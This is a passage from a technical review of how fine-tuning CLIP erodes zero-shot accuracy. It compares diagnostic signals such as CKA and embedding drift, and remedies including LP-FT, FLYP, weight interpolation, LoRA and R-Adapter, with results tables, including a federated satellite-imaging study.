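The study also tracked the relative size of the weight change and embedding drift, which is one minus the cosine between an image's final vectors before and after fine-tuning. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with CIFAR-100 retention across runs. A value of 1 means the signal ranks the runs in the same order as their retention, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order.

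| Signal | EuroSAT and Pets, 48 runs | DTD and GTSRB, 48 runs |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, all blocks | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CKA, blocks 1 to 4 only | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Embedding drift | −0.92 | −0.94 |
| Relative weight change | −0.84 | −0.88 |
| Size of the entropy change, ignoring its sign | −0.84 | −0.73 |
| Entropy change with its sign | 0.36 | 0.31 |

CKA's ranking of the 48 runs on EuroSAT and Pets scored 0.960, and 0.959 when measured after the first of six epochs. Ranking the runs by their accuracy on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after one epoch, which requires labels from the benchmark, scored only slightly higher, at 0.967. Measurements after one epoch work because the order of the runs hardly changes later. The learning rate peaks near the start of Xia's schedule, and the median run completed 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. A schedule with a longer warm-up might make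 the first epoch less informative.

The signed change in entropy, which Xia originally expected to track forgetting, reached a correlation of only 0.361 across the pooled datasets. The April study had found stronger correlations between entropy and CIFAR-100 accuracy, 0.61 on EuroSAT and 0.90 on Pets, but Xia had calculated those separately for each dataset. On EuroSAT, the chosen full fine-tuning and LoRA runs increased entropy by almost the same amount, 0.99% and 0.98%, but retained 41.2% and 86.4% of CIFAR-100 accuracy. Their CKA values did differ, at 0.80 and 0.90.

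CKA can also rank runs wrongly when they are fine-tuned on different datasets. The chosen full fine-tuning run on Pets had a lower CKA than the one on traffic signs (0.68 against 0.71) but retained three times as much zero-shot accuracy (21.8% against 7.0%). CKA is therefore safer for choosing among runs on one dataset than for predicting how much zero-shot accuracy will be lost by fine-tuning on a new one. Even on one dataset, it was not always the best selector. Among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, choosing by embedding drift gave a run that retained 56.9%, choosing by CKA gave one that retained 50.1%, and choosing by the size of the entropy change gave one that retained 24.0%, below the 41.2% expected from a random choice.

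### Why the entropy change has no fixed sign

Xia split the average entropy change into the contributions of blocks 1 to 6 and blocks 7 to 12. The late blocks' contribution had the same sign as the total in all 48 runs on ViT-B/32 and all 36 on ViT-B/16, and it made up a median of 93% of the change. The early blocks' contribution matched the sign of the total in 27 of 48 runs, close to chance. Under full fine-tuning on Pets at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the entropy of block 12 fell by 18.5%, while the entropies of blocks 1 to 4 stayed within 1.8% of their pretrained values.

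Xia attributes the sign of the entropy change to where the useful evidence lies in the image. Land use shows in the texture of the whole tile, so attention broadens, while a cat or dog breed shows in a single object, so attention narrows. Xia stated this before running the other two datasets, and it predicted broader attention for textures (DTD) and narrower attention for traffic signs (GTSRB). Attention in the late blocks broadened in seven of the eight DTD configurations and in none of the eight GTSRB ones. A very high learning rate can override this tendency, as in full fine-tuning on EuroSAT at 10⁻⁴. The direction of the entropy change therefore depends on the task and the step size, which is why it is a poor indicator of forgetting.

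### Tuning only the last block

Large changes in the late blocks are not necessarily harmful. Xia's last-block run on EuroSAT changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did but kept far more CIFAR-100 accuracy (83.8% against 22.3%). This is the plainest evidence in the study that the size of an update does not determine how much accuracy is lost. Under the second-order estimate, the curvature along the last-block change would have to be much lower than along the full fine-tuning change.

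A likely reason is that a change in block 1 alters the input to all 11 later blocks, whose pretrained weights suit the original input, while a change in block 12 affects only the final projection to the image vector. If so, modest changes to early blocks could do more harm than a large narrowing of attention in late ones, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.92 for CKA in blocks 1 to 4. However, Xia did not test blocks separately at equal target accuracy, and a run that trained only one block may simply have learned less about satellite tiles.

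### Which theoretical claims the measurements support

CKA is computed from target images, yet across runs it correlates with accuracy on other images. This would not happen in the strict linear model, where the target features could change a great deal while the features of images in other directions stayed the same. The correlation therefore supports the view that target and outside images share directions in the encoder, so their features change together.

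CKA ignores rotation. In the two-dimensional example, where every image vector turns by 10°, CKA stays at exactly 1 even though the cat is now classified as a dog. If fine-tuning only rotated the features away from the text, CKA would not track retention. Its high correlation with retention suggests that fine-tuning also rearranges the images relative to one another, which agrees with the probe losses that Mukhoti and colleagues measured. Embedding drift, which is sensitive to rotation, correlates with retention almost as strongly, so rotation and rearrangement probably grow together as the learning rate rises.

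The data are not enough to rank these explanations. The 48 runs on EuroSAT and Pets come from only 16 configurations with three seeds each. Resampling the configurations distinguished CKA from the signed entropy change, but not from embedding drift or the plain size of the weight change. Xia's signals also can't test the role of the random classifier in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, because all the runs in the main grid used the same kind of classifier.

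Xia describes all the findings as correlational. A higher learning rate increases every kind of change inside the model and lowers retention, so a signal could rank the runs perfectly by retention without being part of the cause. A causal test has to change the features while keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. Mukhoti and colleagues came close to this by comparing a penalty on weight movement with a penalty on feature movement. With the feature penalty, the weights moved farther from their pretrained values than with the weight penalty, but the features moved less and the encoder forgot less.

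## Experiments that protect or restore zero-shot accuracy

Most of the comparisons so far set LoRA against plain full fine-tuning, which trains the encoder with cross-entropy and uses the resulting weights unchanged. Changing one part of that method can preserve much of the zero-shot accuracy. Researchers can train the classifier before the encoder, keep CLIP's contrastive loss, or average the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. All three approaches date from 2021 and 2022, and most of the evidence for them comes from tests under distribution shift. Later experiments compare them with LoRA or test them on outside benchmarks.

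### Training the classifier first

Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT, which trains a linear probe and then fine-tunes the whole model starting from the probe's classifier. Linear probing takes little compute, so the total is close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. According to their theory, the features change less because the classifier already fits the data, leaving little error for the encoder to correct.

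LP-FT was about 1 point more accurate than full fine-tuning on the target dataset and about 10 points more accurate on the shifted images, averaged over ten distribution shifts. It was also more accurate than linear probing on both. Some experiments used CLIP and others used MoCo-v2, an image-only model.

Goyal and colleagues later compared LP-FT with other remedies on CLIP ViT-B/16, with ImageNet as the target. They used only ImageNet validation images to choose each method's learning rate, weight decay and early-stopping point. The table gives ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy over five ImageNet variants, which tests robustness to distribution shift. The two right-hand columns give results for the same models after their weights were interpolated with those of pretrained CLIP.

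| Method | ImageNet | Five variants | ImageNet, interpolated | Five variants, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 68.3% | 58.7% | – | – |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 57.2% | 80.0% | 58.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4% | 54.8% | 82.5% | 61.3% |
| Full fine-tuning with a penalty on weight movement | 81.6% | 57.9% | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| LP-FT | 81.8% | 60.5% | 82.1% | 61.8% |
| FLYP (contrastive loss) | 82.6% | 60.2% | 82.9% | 63.2% |

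LP-FT, which trains a linear probe before fine-tuning the whole model, scored 5.7 points higher than full fine-tuning on the ImageNet variants and lost no accuracy on ImageNet itself. The full fine-tuning baseline started its classifier from the text vectors, so avoiding a random start does not explain the whole gain. A classifier made from the text vectors gets 68.3% of ImageNet images right, compared with 79.9% for a trained probe, so starting from it still leaves much more error to change the encoder during fine-tuning.

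LP-FT did not help on every dataset. On iWildCam's wildlife photographs, it scored 34.7 on unfamiliar cameras, compared with 35.0 for full fine-tuning. It did raise accuracy on some fine-grained datasets with no distribution shift, from 84.4% to 89.4% on car models and from 90.4% to 97.9% on flowers.

These experiments evaluate the trained classifier, so they don't show how well LP-FT preserves CLIP's ability to match images with text. Because LP-FT changes the image features less, it should also help on an outside benchmark. But the linear probe's columns are not text vectors, and the fine-tuning stage has no constraint that keeps the image features aligned with CLIP's text encoder.

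### Keeping the contrastive loss

FLYP, Goyal and colleagues' method of turning labels into captions and continuing CLIP's original training, was the most accurate on ImageNet and roughly tied with LP-FT on the variants. They argue that the match with pretraining matters as a whole, because no single change to the recipe accounts for all of the gain. On iWildCam's unfamiliar cameras, replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy lowered the score by 0.6 points, and freezing the text encoder lowered it by 1.3. Training with one phrasing of each class name instead of 80 made no difference.

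This protection did not extend to outside benchmarks. In the rank sweep by Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, contrastive full fine-tuning almost exactly matched FLYP's ImageNet accuracy but lost 14 points on outside benchmarks. Mukhoti and colleagues found that FLYP usually damaged image features more than cross-entropy fine-tuning did. A user who saw only the results on ImageNet variants would conclude that contrastive fine-tuning had improved CLIP overall.

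One reason may be that FLYP uses CLIP's training method but with narrower captions, which name only the target classes in fixed phrasings and leave out everything else in the picture.

Contrastive fine-tuning can reduce zero-shot accuracy even with broad captions. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on DFN-12M, a large set of captioned web images. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped sharply in the first epoch, and longer training did not easily recover it. The same drop appeared when training continued on the pretraining data, so a change of data cannot be the whole cause.

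Mehta and colleagues attribute the loss of zero-shot accuracy to the way training restarts. The contrastive loss for an image divides by a sum over all the other captions, but a batch contains only a sample of them, and dividing by a noisy sum gives a biased result. For example, if the true sum is 2 but batches give 1 or 3 equally often, the average of 1/sum is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Long training runs can correct for this with running estimates, but those estimates start from scratch when fine-tuning begins. In their theorem, the number of steps needed depends on the starting model's distance from the best one plus the error in the starting estimates. A pretrained model is already good, so the error in the estimates is the larger term.

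One remedy first runs through data with CLIP's weights frozen, updating only the optimiser's running averages. Training then starts from those averages, with a modified loss that stops penalising a wrong caption once its similarity is far enough below that of the right one. The method improved SigLIP ViT-B/16 by up to 2.5 points on ImageNet and its variants, and by 1.2 points on DataComp, a broad collection of zero-shot tasks.

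The warm-up may also work by shortening the first steps. Adam normally moves every weight by the full learning rate on its first step. After a frozen warm-up, noise from different batches cancels in the average gradient but not in the average squared gradient, so the ratio that sets the step size is smaller. The method provides a general improvement on web data and has no target dataset on which to compare it with LoRA.

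### A contrastive test on outside benchmarks

*Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea behind FLYP on 14 outside datasets. Its purpose was different: to make CLIP resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image's pixels that make a model misclassify it. The usual defence fine-tunes the image encoder with cross-entropy on ImageNet images altered in this way, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

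AdvFLYP replaces both the data and the loss. It uses one million image-caption pairs from the web and alters the images in each batch to make the contrastive loss as large as possible. It then trains the image encoder to match the altered images with their captions. Unlike FLYP, it keeps the text encoder frozen. A fuller version adds two penalties, one for changes in the image features and one for changes in the image-text scores.

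All the models below use ViT-B/32. "Under attack" is the average over three kinds of attack.

| Method | Training data | Ordinary images | Retention | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | – | 62.0% | 100% | 2.4% |
| TeCoA (cross-entropy) | ImageNet | 51.4% | 83% | 33.0% |
| PMG-AFT (cross-entropy, with a penalty for departing from CLIP's outputs) | ImageNet | 54.3% | 87% | 34.9% |
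| AdvFLYP | Web pairs | 54.3% | 87% | 35.6% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | Web pairs | 55.8% | 90% | 38.4% |
| FARE (no labels or captions) | ImageNet | 59.5% | 96% | 22.1% |

AdvFLYP kept about 3 points more ordinary accuracy than TeCoA and was more robust, but the two methods differ in both training data and loss. Two further runs help separate these effects. Applying FLYP directly to altered ImageNet images did no better than the earlier methods. Contrastive training on ImageNet with descriptive captions written by a language model did help, but less than web data did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied images and text, which agrees with the earlier finding that broad training data causes less forgetting.

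A penalty can preserve as much accuracy on ordinary images as a change of training data. PMG-AFT, trained on ImageNet, matched plain AdvFLYP on ordinary images. Adding only the feature penalty to AdvFLYP raised ordinary accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under AutoAttack, the strictest of the three attacks, unchanged at about 35%. FARE, which only trains the encoder to give altered images the same features as the originals, kept the most ordinary accuracy and gained the least robustness.

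These losses come from training on attacks, which ordinary fine-tuning does not involve, so the retention figures are weak evidence of what happens in a typical run on pet breeds or textures.

### Averaging the weights afterwards

Weight interpolation leaves training alone and changes the model at the end. For pretrained weights θ₀ and fine-tuned weights θ₁, the new weights are

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

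This α is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α that scales a LoRA correction. If a weight was 0.200 before fine-tuning and 0.212 after, its value in the halfway model (α = 0.5) is 0.206. The result is a single network that runs as fast as the original.

It is surprising that averaging the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP works, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts gives a model no better than guessing. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

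The second-order estimate of forgetting suggests why the middle of that line can be better than a simple compromise. If the harm to old abilities grows with the square of the weight change, halving the change leaves a quarter of the harm. By the same reasoning, if the fine-tuned weights are at a minimum of the target loss, the halfway model keeps three quarters of the benefit on the target task. Real accuracies follow these curves only loosely.

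Wortsman and colleagues tested the method, which they named WiSE-FT, on a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and measured its average accuracy on five ImageNet variants.

| Model | ImageNet | Five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Halfway between them | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The model halfway between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5) beat both of those models on the ImageNet variants and was slightly better than the fine-tuned model on ImageNet itself. "Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" recommends α = 0.5 when nothing else is known. Choosing the best α separately for ImageNet and for the variants raised accuracy to only 87.1% and 77.4%, respectively.

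Interpolation also improved target accuracy on six other datasets, including textures (81.9% to 84.6%) and car models (91.6% to 93.3%). Interpolating halfway also raised accuracy on the ImageNet variants by more than 7 points for BASIC-L, a larger model of the same general kind as CLIP.

The same experiments are a reason to distrust comparisons that choose a learning rate by target accuracy alone. With ViT-B/16 fine-tuned for ten epochs, learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave accuracies that differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Interpolating the high-rate model removed its disadvantage under shift. None of the settings that Wortsman and colleagues varied produced a model better than the best interpolated ones, and only keeping a running average of the weights during training matched them.

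Interpolation can supply much of the benefit of the other remedies, as the table from Goyal and colleagues shows. They chose α by ImageNet validation accuracy. Interpolation raised plain full fine-tuning from 54.8% to 61.3% on the variants, above LP-FT and FLYP without interpolation. When all three were interpolated, LP-FT was half a point ahead of plain fine-tuning and FLYP about two points ahead. Interpolation helped much less when fine-tuning included a penalty on weight movement, because the weights had already stayed close to their pretrained values.

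### Interpolation tested on outside benchmarks

WiSE-FT averages the classifier along with the encoder, so it labels only the target classes. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, adapted the method so that the model could still classify anything. Their version, PAINT, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the image encoder on the target dataset, using CLIP's frozen text vectors as the classifier.
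2. Interpolate between the pretrained and fine-tuned encoders.
3. Choose α by accuracy on validation images from the target and from one other dataset that the model should not forget, usually ImageNet.

Freezing the text vectors had a negligible effect on target accuracy in their checks on digits, satellite tiles and scenes.

PAINT raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 15 to 60 points on nine datasets where CLIP was weak, while accuracy on ImageNet, which was not among the nine, fell by less than one point. The model was fine-tuned on each dataset separately for 2,000 steps, using AdamW with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The interpolation weight α was chosen partly by ImageNet accuracy, which favours PAINT, but results were similar when CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food-101 or STL-10 replaced ImageNet.

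Ilharco and colleagues compared PAINT with stopping early, penalising weight movement, and changing hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Each of these alternatives gave some trade-off between target and ImageNet accuracy. Varying PAINT's interpolation coefficient α recovered those trade-offs from a single fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning settings did not have to be chosen in advance to protect CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. Interpolation can therefore replace part of the learning-rate sweep that a comparison with LoRA needs, with less compute.

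Two older continual-learning methods served as further comparisons. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the pretraining data. On ViT-B/16 it gave a slightly better trade-off than interpolation on digits and satellite tiles and a worse one on scenes. It also requires the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not released, so the test used an open reproduction of CLIP. Learning without forgetting adds a distillation penalty like the one in Zheng and colleagues' ZSCL. PAINT matched or beat it on all three targets, and interpolating the distilled model improved it further.

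Interpolation lost less accuracy on larger vision transformers, whose weights and features also changed less during fine-tuning. It worked worse on ResNets than on transformers of similar size.

The loss is harder to repair when CLIP is fine-tuned repeatedly. When ViT-B/32 learned the nine tasks one after another without interpolation, its combined score, which weights the new tasks and ImageNet equally, ended 4.6 points below pretrained CLIP's. Interpolating after each task turned this into a gain of 11 points. Where the data was available, training on all nine datasets together worked better still. For ViT-L/14, it produced one model that came within half a point of using a separate specialist model for each task.

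In some experiments, accuracy also improved on classes left out of training. Ilharco and colleagues split each dataset's classes in half, trained on one half and tested on the other. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose in all nine cases, by between 0.8 and 19.4 points. They also taught CLIP to count objects using images with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 of them. Accuracy on images with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a point. The images in the counting test come from the same source as the training images, which makes the task easier than an outside benchmark.

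### Interpolated full fine-tuning against LoRA

The original PAINT experiments did not include LoRA. Xia's *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* compares the two directly, using ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on satellite tiles, with CIFAR-100 as the outside benchmark. Xia retrained the full fine-tuning runs with three seeds and moved the encoder halfway back towards pretrained CLIP.

| EuroSAT model | Target accuracy | CIFAR-100 retention | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
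|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, original runs | 97.2% | 41.2% | about 25% |
| Full fine-tuning, retrained | – | 43.9% | about 27% |
| The retrained runs, halfway back (α = 0.5) | 94.5% | 90.8% | about 56% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 95.2% | 86.4% | about 53% |

After full fine-tuning, the models lost 56.1% of their pretrained accuracy on CIFAR-100. Models interpolated halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights lost 9.2%, about a sixth as much. The quadratic estimate predicts a loss a quarter as large, so interpolation preserved more accuracy than predicted.

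Plain full fine-tuning retained 45 points less zero-shot accuracy than LoRA. After interpolation, it retained 4 points more than LoRA, but its target accuracy was 0.7 points lower.

A slightly larger α would make the comparison fairer by raising target accuracy towards LoRA's 95.2%. The published figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that target accuracy is 97.2% at α = 1, as in the original runs, and that lost retention follows a power curve through the two measured points. If target accuracy rises linearly between α = 0.5 and α = 1, the model matches LoRA's target accuracy at α ≈ 0.63 and retains about 83%. If it levels off as the quadratic argument predicts, the model matches it at α ≈ 0.57 and retains about 87%. LoRA retains 86.4%, which is within that range, so the two approaches are about equal on this dataset.

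This result weakens the claim that LoRA is better at preserving zero-shot accuracy. LoRA clearly beats full fine-tuning without weight averaging, but on EuroSAT, averaging removes most of that advantage and takes no extra training. A low-rank update is therefore not necessary for retaining zero-shot accuracy well.

The evidence is still thin, because it covers one target dataset, one outside benchmark and one value of α. On Pets, LoRA retained 97.7% and was also more accurate than full fine-tuning on the target, so interpolation would have little room to improve on it. Interpolation is more promising on traffic signs, where LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 14 points of target accuracy, so an interpolated model could lose several points and still be more accurate than LoRA. Traffic signs were also among the nine datasets on which PAINT worked with the larger ViT-L/14.

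LoRA can use the same remedy. If ΔW is its correction to a weight matrix W, interpolation gives

(1 − α)W + α(W + ΔW) = W + αΔW

so a user only has to multiply the correction by α. This needs no second copy of the model, and the user can change α at any time while the correction is stored separately. A full comparison has to interpolate both methods.

### Interpolating LoRA and other adapters

In 2025, Mai, Zhang and colleagues made that comparison under distribution shift in *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They initialized a classifier for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the text vectors, discarded the text encoder, and trained on ImageNet with 100 images per class. They tested on four ImageNet variants but not on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects. The table shows results without interpolation for full fine-tuning and some of the eight parameter-efficient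 methods.

| Method | ImageNet | Four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| BitFit | 75.3% | 55.4% |
| Convpass (adapters that compare neighbouring patches) | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| LoRA | 76.6% | 55.9% |
| Houlsby adapter (two small networks per layer) | 75.0% | 56.9% |

Parameter-efficient methods were 12 to 14 points ahead on the variants at about the same ImageNet accuracy, with only small gaps among them. BitFit, which lost the most outside accuracy in Niss and colleagues' experiments, did almost as well as LoRA here. That supports the suspicion that its high learning rate caused the earlier losses, although the two studies ran different tests.

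No method in the table kept all of CLIP's robustness. Pretrained ViT-B/16 averages 59.5% on the same four variants, based on the scores for each in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues). LoRA averages about 4 points lower and full fine-tuning 17 points lower.

The full fine-tuning baseline is also unusually weak. Kim and colleagues report that the same backbone, fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, averages 53.7% on these variants, 11 points higher. The smaller training set may explain part of the gap. The training settings may also contribute, since the learning rate strongly affected accuracy under distribution shift in the WiSE-FT experiments.

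Mai and colleagues then interpolated every model with pretrained CLIP. For LoRA they scaled the correction as in the formula above, for BitFit they averaged the bias terms, and for adapters they scaled the added modules' output. Interpolation improved both ImageNet and shifted accuracy for the parameter-efficient methods. It helped full fine-tuning more, and the interpolated fully fine-tuned model was more accurate than the interpolated parameter-efficient ones on both. They present this as an open puzzle for research on robust parameter-efficient methods.

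One possible explanation is that a low-rank update reduces forgetting partly by restricting what the model learns, while interpolation reduces it after unrestricted training. The same ranking may not hold on outside benchmarks, where the model has had no labelled training on the classes.

### An adapter designed for averaging

Kim and colleagues had combined the two ideas in 2024 in R-Adapter. They insert a small linear layer after the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer in both encoders. If W is the pretrained matrix just before the adapter and A is the adapter's trained matrix, the adapted layer computes W(A + I), where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying A by α before merging gives

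W(αA + I) = αW(A + I) + (1 − α)W

This is the same interpolation formula, applied to one layer. R-Adapter also switches off adapters at random during training and keeps a running average of their weights. Its contrastive loss accepts several correct captions for one image, which avoids FLYP's problem of pushing an image away from captions that fit it.

The component tests on ViT-B/32 start with the adapter alone and add the other parts in turn to show which matters most under distribution shift.

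| Version | ImageNet | Five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 63.4% | 48.7% |
| Adapter alone | 77.5% | 47.7% |
| Adapter scaled by α = 0.5 | 76.5% | 53.5% |
| The same, with random switching-off and running average | 76.6% | 53.7% |
| Complete R-Adapter, with the new loss | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| WiSE-FT, for comparison | 76.6% | 52.4% |

The adapter alone scored a point below pretrained CLIP on the variants. Halving its update accounted for 5.8 points of the full method's 6.6-point gain. Freezing the original weights gave little protection until the researchers also scaled down the update.

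R-Adapter also outperformed WiSE-FT on the ImageNet variants with larger backbones. With ViT-B/16, R-Adapter scored 82.0% on ImageNet and 64.8% on the variants, compared with 81.7% and 63.0% for WiSE-FT. With the large 336-pixel model, both scored 86.8% on ImageNet, but R-Adapter scored 78.9% on the variants and WiSE-FT 76.9%. FLYP with interpolation scored higher than R-Adapter on ImageNet with ViT-B/16, at 82.9%, but 1.7 points lower on the variants.

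The standard version of this adapter has full rank and trains 20.5 million weights on ViT-B/32, or 13% of the two encoders. Kim and colleagues also tried lower ranks, always with scaling on. ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.5% at rank 4 to 76.7% at rank 128 and 77.7% at full rank, and accuracy on the variants rose from 51.7% to 53.7% and 54.3%. Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues had found the opposite for unscaled LoRA, whose accuracy on the variants fell below pretrained CLIP's at rank 128. Extra capacity seems to help under distribution shift when interpolation is used, which agrees with Mai and colleagues' strong result for interpolated full fine-tuning.

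R-Adapter's ImageNet classification tests measure accuracy under distribution shift, while an image-segmentation test comes somewhat closer to an outside benchmark. Kim and colleagues replaced full fine-tuning with R-Adapter for the CLIP part of OVSeg, a system that labels regions of an image with any category name. After training on COCO captions, this version scored 0.4 to 2.7 points higher than the original on the standard overlap measure for four of five other segmentation datasets, and 0.1 points lower on the fifth.

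## Applied comparisons on satellite images and other specialised data

Pretrained CLIP is weak on satellite and medical images, so researchers in those fields often fine-tune it on large collections of their own images. *DALIP* (2025) notes that most of the resulting models lose CLIP's general ability. Few applied papers measure that loss for more than one method. The fullest comparison is in satellite imaging, where Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues adapted the same CLIP model in five ways and tested each version on two other satellite datasets and on ImageNet (*On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning*, 2026).

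### Eight countries, one shared model

In federated learning, several data owners train a shared model without pooling their images. Each owner trains its own copy, and a central server averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. Lösche and colleagues simulated this with BigEarthNet-S2, a collection of Sentinel-2 satellite images labelled with the types of land cover they show, treating each of eight European countries as one owner. Land cover differs between countries such as Finland and Portugal, so training changes each copy of the model in a different way.

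The backbone was ViT-L/14. In each round, every country trained for three epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. LoRA had rank 8 and α = 16 and covered the query and value matrices of both encoders. Its adapters on those matrices account for all 1.08 million trained weights, so the visual projection stayed frozen, unlike in Xia's runs. CoOp trained 61 prompt vectors.

The target score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the model ranks images that contain a land-cover type above images that don't. EuroSAT also consists of Sentinel-2 images, while RESISC45 has more varied satellite scenes that differ widely in scale and viewpoint.

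| What trains | Trained weights | BigEarthNet-S2 (mAP) | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot CLIP) | 0 | 26.2 | 44.8% | 69.2% | 75.6% |
| Both encoders (full fine-tuning) | 427.6 million | 78.3 | 40.0% | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Image encoder only | 304.0 million | 74.8 | 34.2% | 31.8% | 63.1% |
| Text encoder only | 123.7 million | 68.8 | 45.5% | 54.9% | 61.9% |
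| CoOp | 47,000 | 66.5 | 19.1% | 34.3% | 23.5% |
| LoRA | 1.08 million | 79.1 | 19.9% | 40.4% | 75.1% |

### The ranking depends on the outside benchmark

LoRA kept 99% of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while full fine-tuning kept 10%. LoRA also scored slightly higher on the target task, so it did not retain ImageNet accuracy simply by learning less. However, it learned the rarer land-cover types less well, and its mAP with all types weighted equally was 58.7, compared with 61.8 for full fine-tuning.

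On EuroSAT, unlike on ImageNet, LoRA lost more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning. It fell from 44.8% to 19.9%, while full fine-tuning fell only to 40.0%. Testing only on ImageNet would hide this loss, because LoRA's accuracy barely drops there.

On RESISC45, LoRA was 25 points ahead of full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning's advantage on EuroSAT does not extend to all satellite images. LoRA retained 44% of zero-shot accuracy on EuroSAT, 58% on RESISC45 and 99% on ImageNet, while full fine-tuning retained 89%, 22% and 10%. LoRA lost the most on the images most like the training data, while full fine-tuning lost the most on those least like it. This fits the suggestion by Niss and colleagues that LoRA confines most of its changes to the part of the embedding space that belongs to the target task. If so, LoRA may protect accuracy much less on a neighbouring satellite dataset than on a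 distant benchmark such as ImageNet.

The EuroSAT figures, however, are the least reliable in the table. EuroSAT has ten classes of roughly equal size, so a gap of 20 points is equivalent to one model consistently mislabelling two classes that the other gets right. Top-five accuracy, a looser measure, was nearly equal, at 79.0% with LoRA and 78.0% with full fine-tuning.

Lösche and colleagues' EuroSAT baseline is also low. In *Mind the Modality Gap*, Zavras, Michail and colleagues (2024) measured 63.7% for pretrained ViT-L/14, 19 points higher, although the two studies agree on ImageNet to within 0.2 points. The class names may explain the difference. Lösche and colleagues took them from each dataset and replaced underscores with spaces, which would leave EuroSAT's run-together folder names, such as "AnnualCrop", unchanged. Zavras and colleagues used the prompts from the original CLIP paper.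 With awkward class names, the scores of several classes may lie close together, and a small change in either encoder could then reorder them.

LoRA's loss of accuracy on EuroSAT may also reflect a bias towards class names seen in training, as on X-TAIL. EuroSAT's "pasture" and "permanent crop" categories have nearly the same names in BigEarthNet, but "highway" is only in EuroSAT. A model trained to match satellite images to BigEarthNet's labels may predict the shared categories too often. This is a guess, because Lösche and colleagues do not break the errors down by class.

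### Training both encoders did far more damage than training either

Training only the image encoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by 12.5 points, and training only the text encoder lowered it by 13.7. Training both lowered it by 67.8 points, far more than the two losses added together. In contrast, Ding and colleagues found that with everyday objects, training both encoders lowered accuracy less than training the image encoder alone.

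A frozen encoder may act as an anchor. If the text vectors stay fixed, satellite images have to move to where CLIP already placed the words for land cover. If both encoders train, images and text can move together to a new arrangement, as long as land-cover images and words still match. Nothing in the loss keeps cat images near the word "cat". Long training gives this drift more time, which could explain the difference from Ding and colleagues' results, but their target classes were also far closer to ImageNet's.

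LoRA also changes both encoders, yet it lost only half a point. At the same learning rate, its weight changes start much smaller than those in full fine-tuning, and they may have stayed too small overall to trigger the anchor problem.

Training only the text encoder gave the best results of any adaptation method on EuroSAT and RESISC45, and it was the only one that did not lose accuracy on EuroSAT. Lösche and colleagues recommend it to users who mainly need transfer to related satellite datasets, though its mAP on the target dataset is about ten points lower than LoRA's.

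### CoOp's loss with the fewest trained weights

CoOp trained about 47,000 weights, 23 times fewer than LoRA, yet its ImageNet accuracy fell to 23.5%. Training few weights therefore does not by itself prevent the loss. CoOp puts the same 61 prompt vectors before every class name, so a change that suits "pastures" also alters the text vectors for "teapot" and "goldfish".

The loss was much smaller in the few-shot comparison by Wang and colleagues, where CoOp, trained on ImageNet, scored about a point below pretrained CLIP on ten other datasets. The prompt has to work with many more kinds of class name on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, than on a list of land-cover types.

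Part of the 52-point loss may come from CoOp's random starting point rather than from forgetting. Lösche and colleagues started the prompt vectors from random values instead of a sensible phrase such as "a photo of a", whereas LoRA starts out identical to pretrained CLIP. The study does not include an ImageNet score for the random prompt before training, which would separate the harm of the starting point from the harm of training.

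CoOp's loss is also easy to undo, because a user who goes back to ordinary phrases has the original CLIP again.

### What the federated design leaves open

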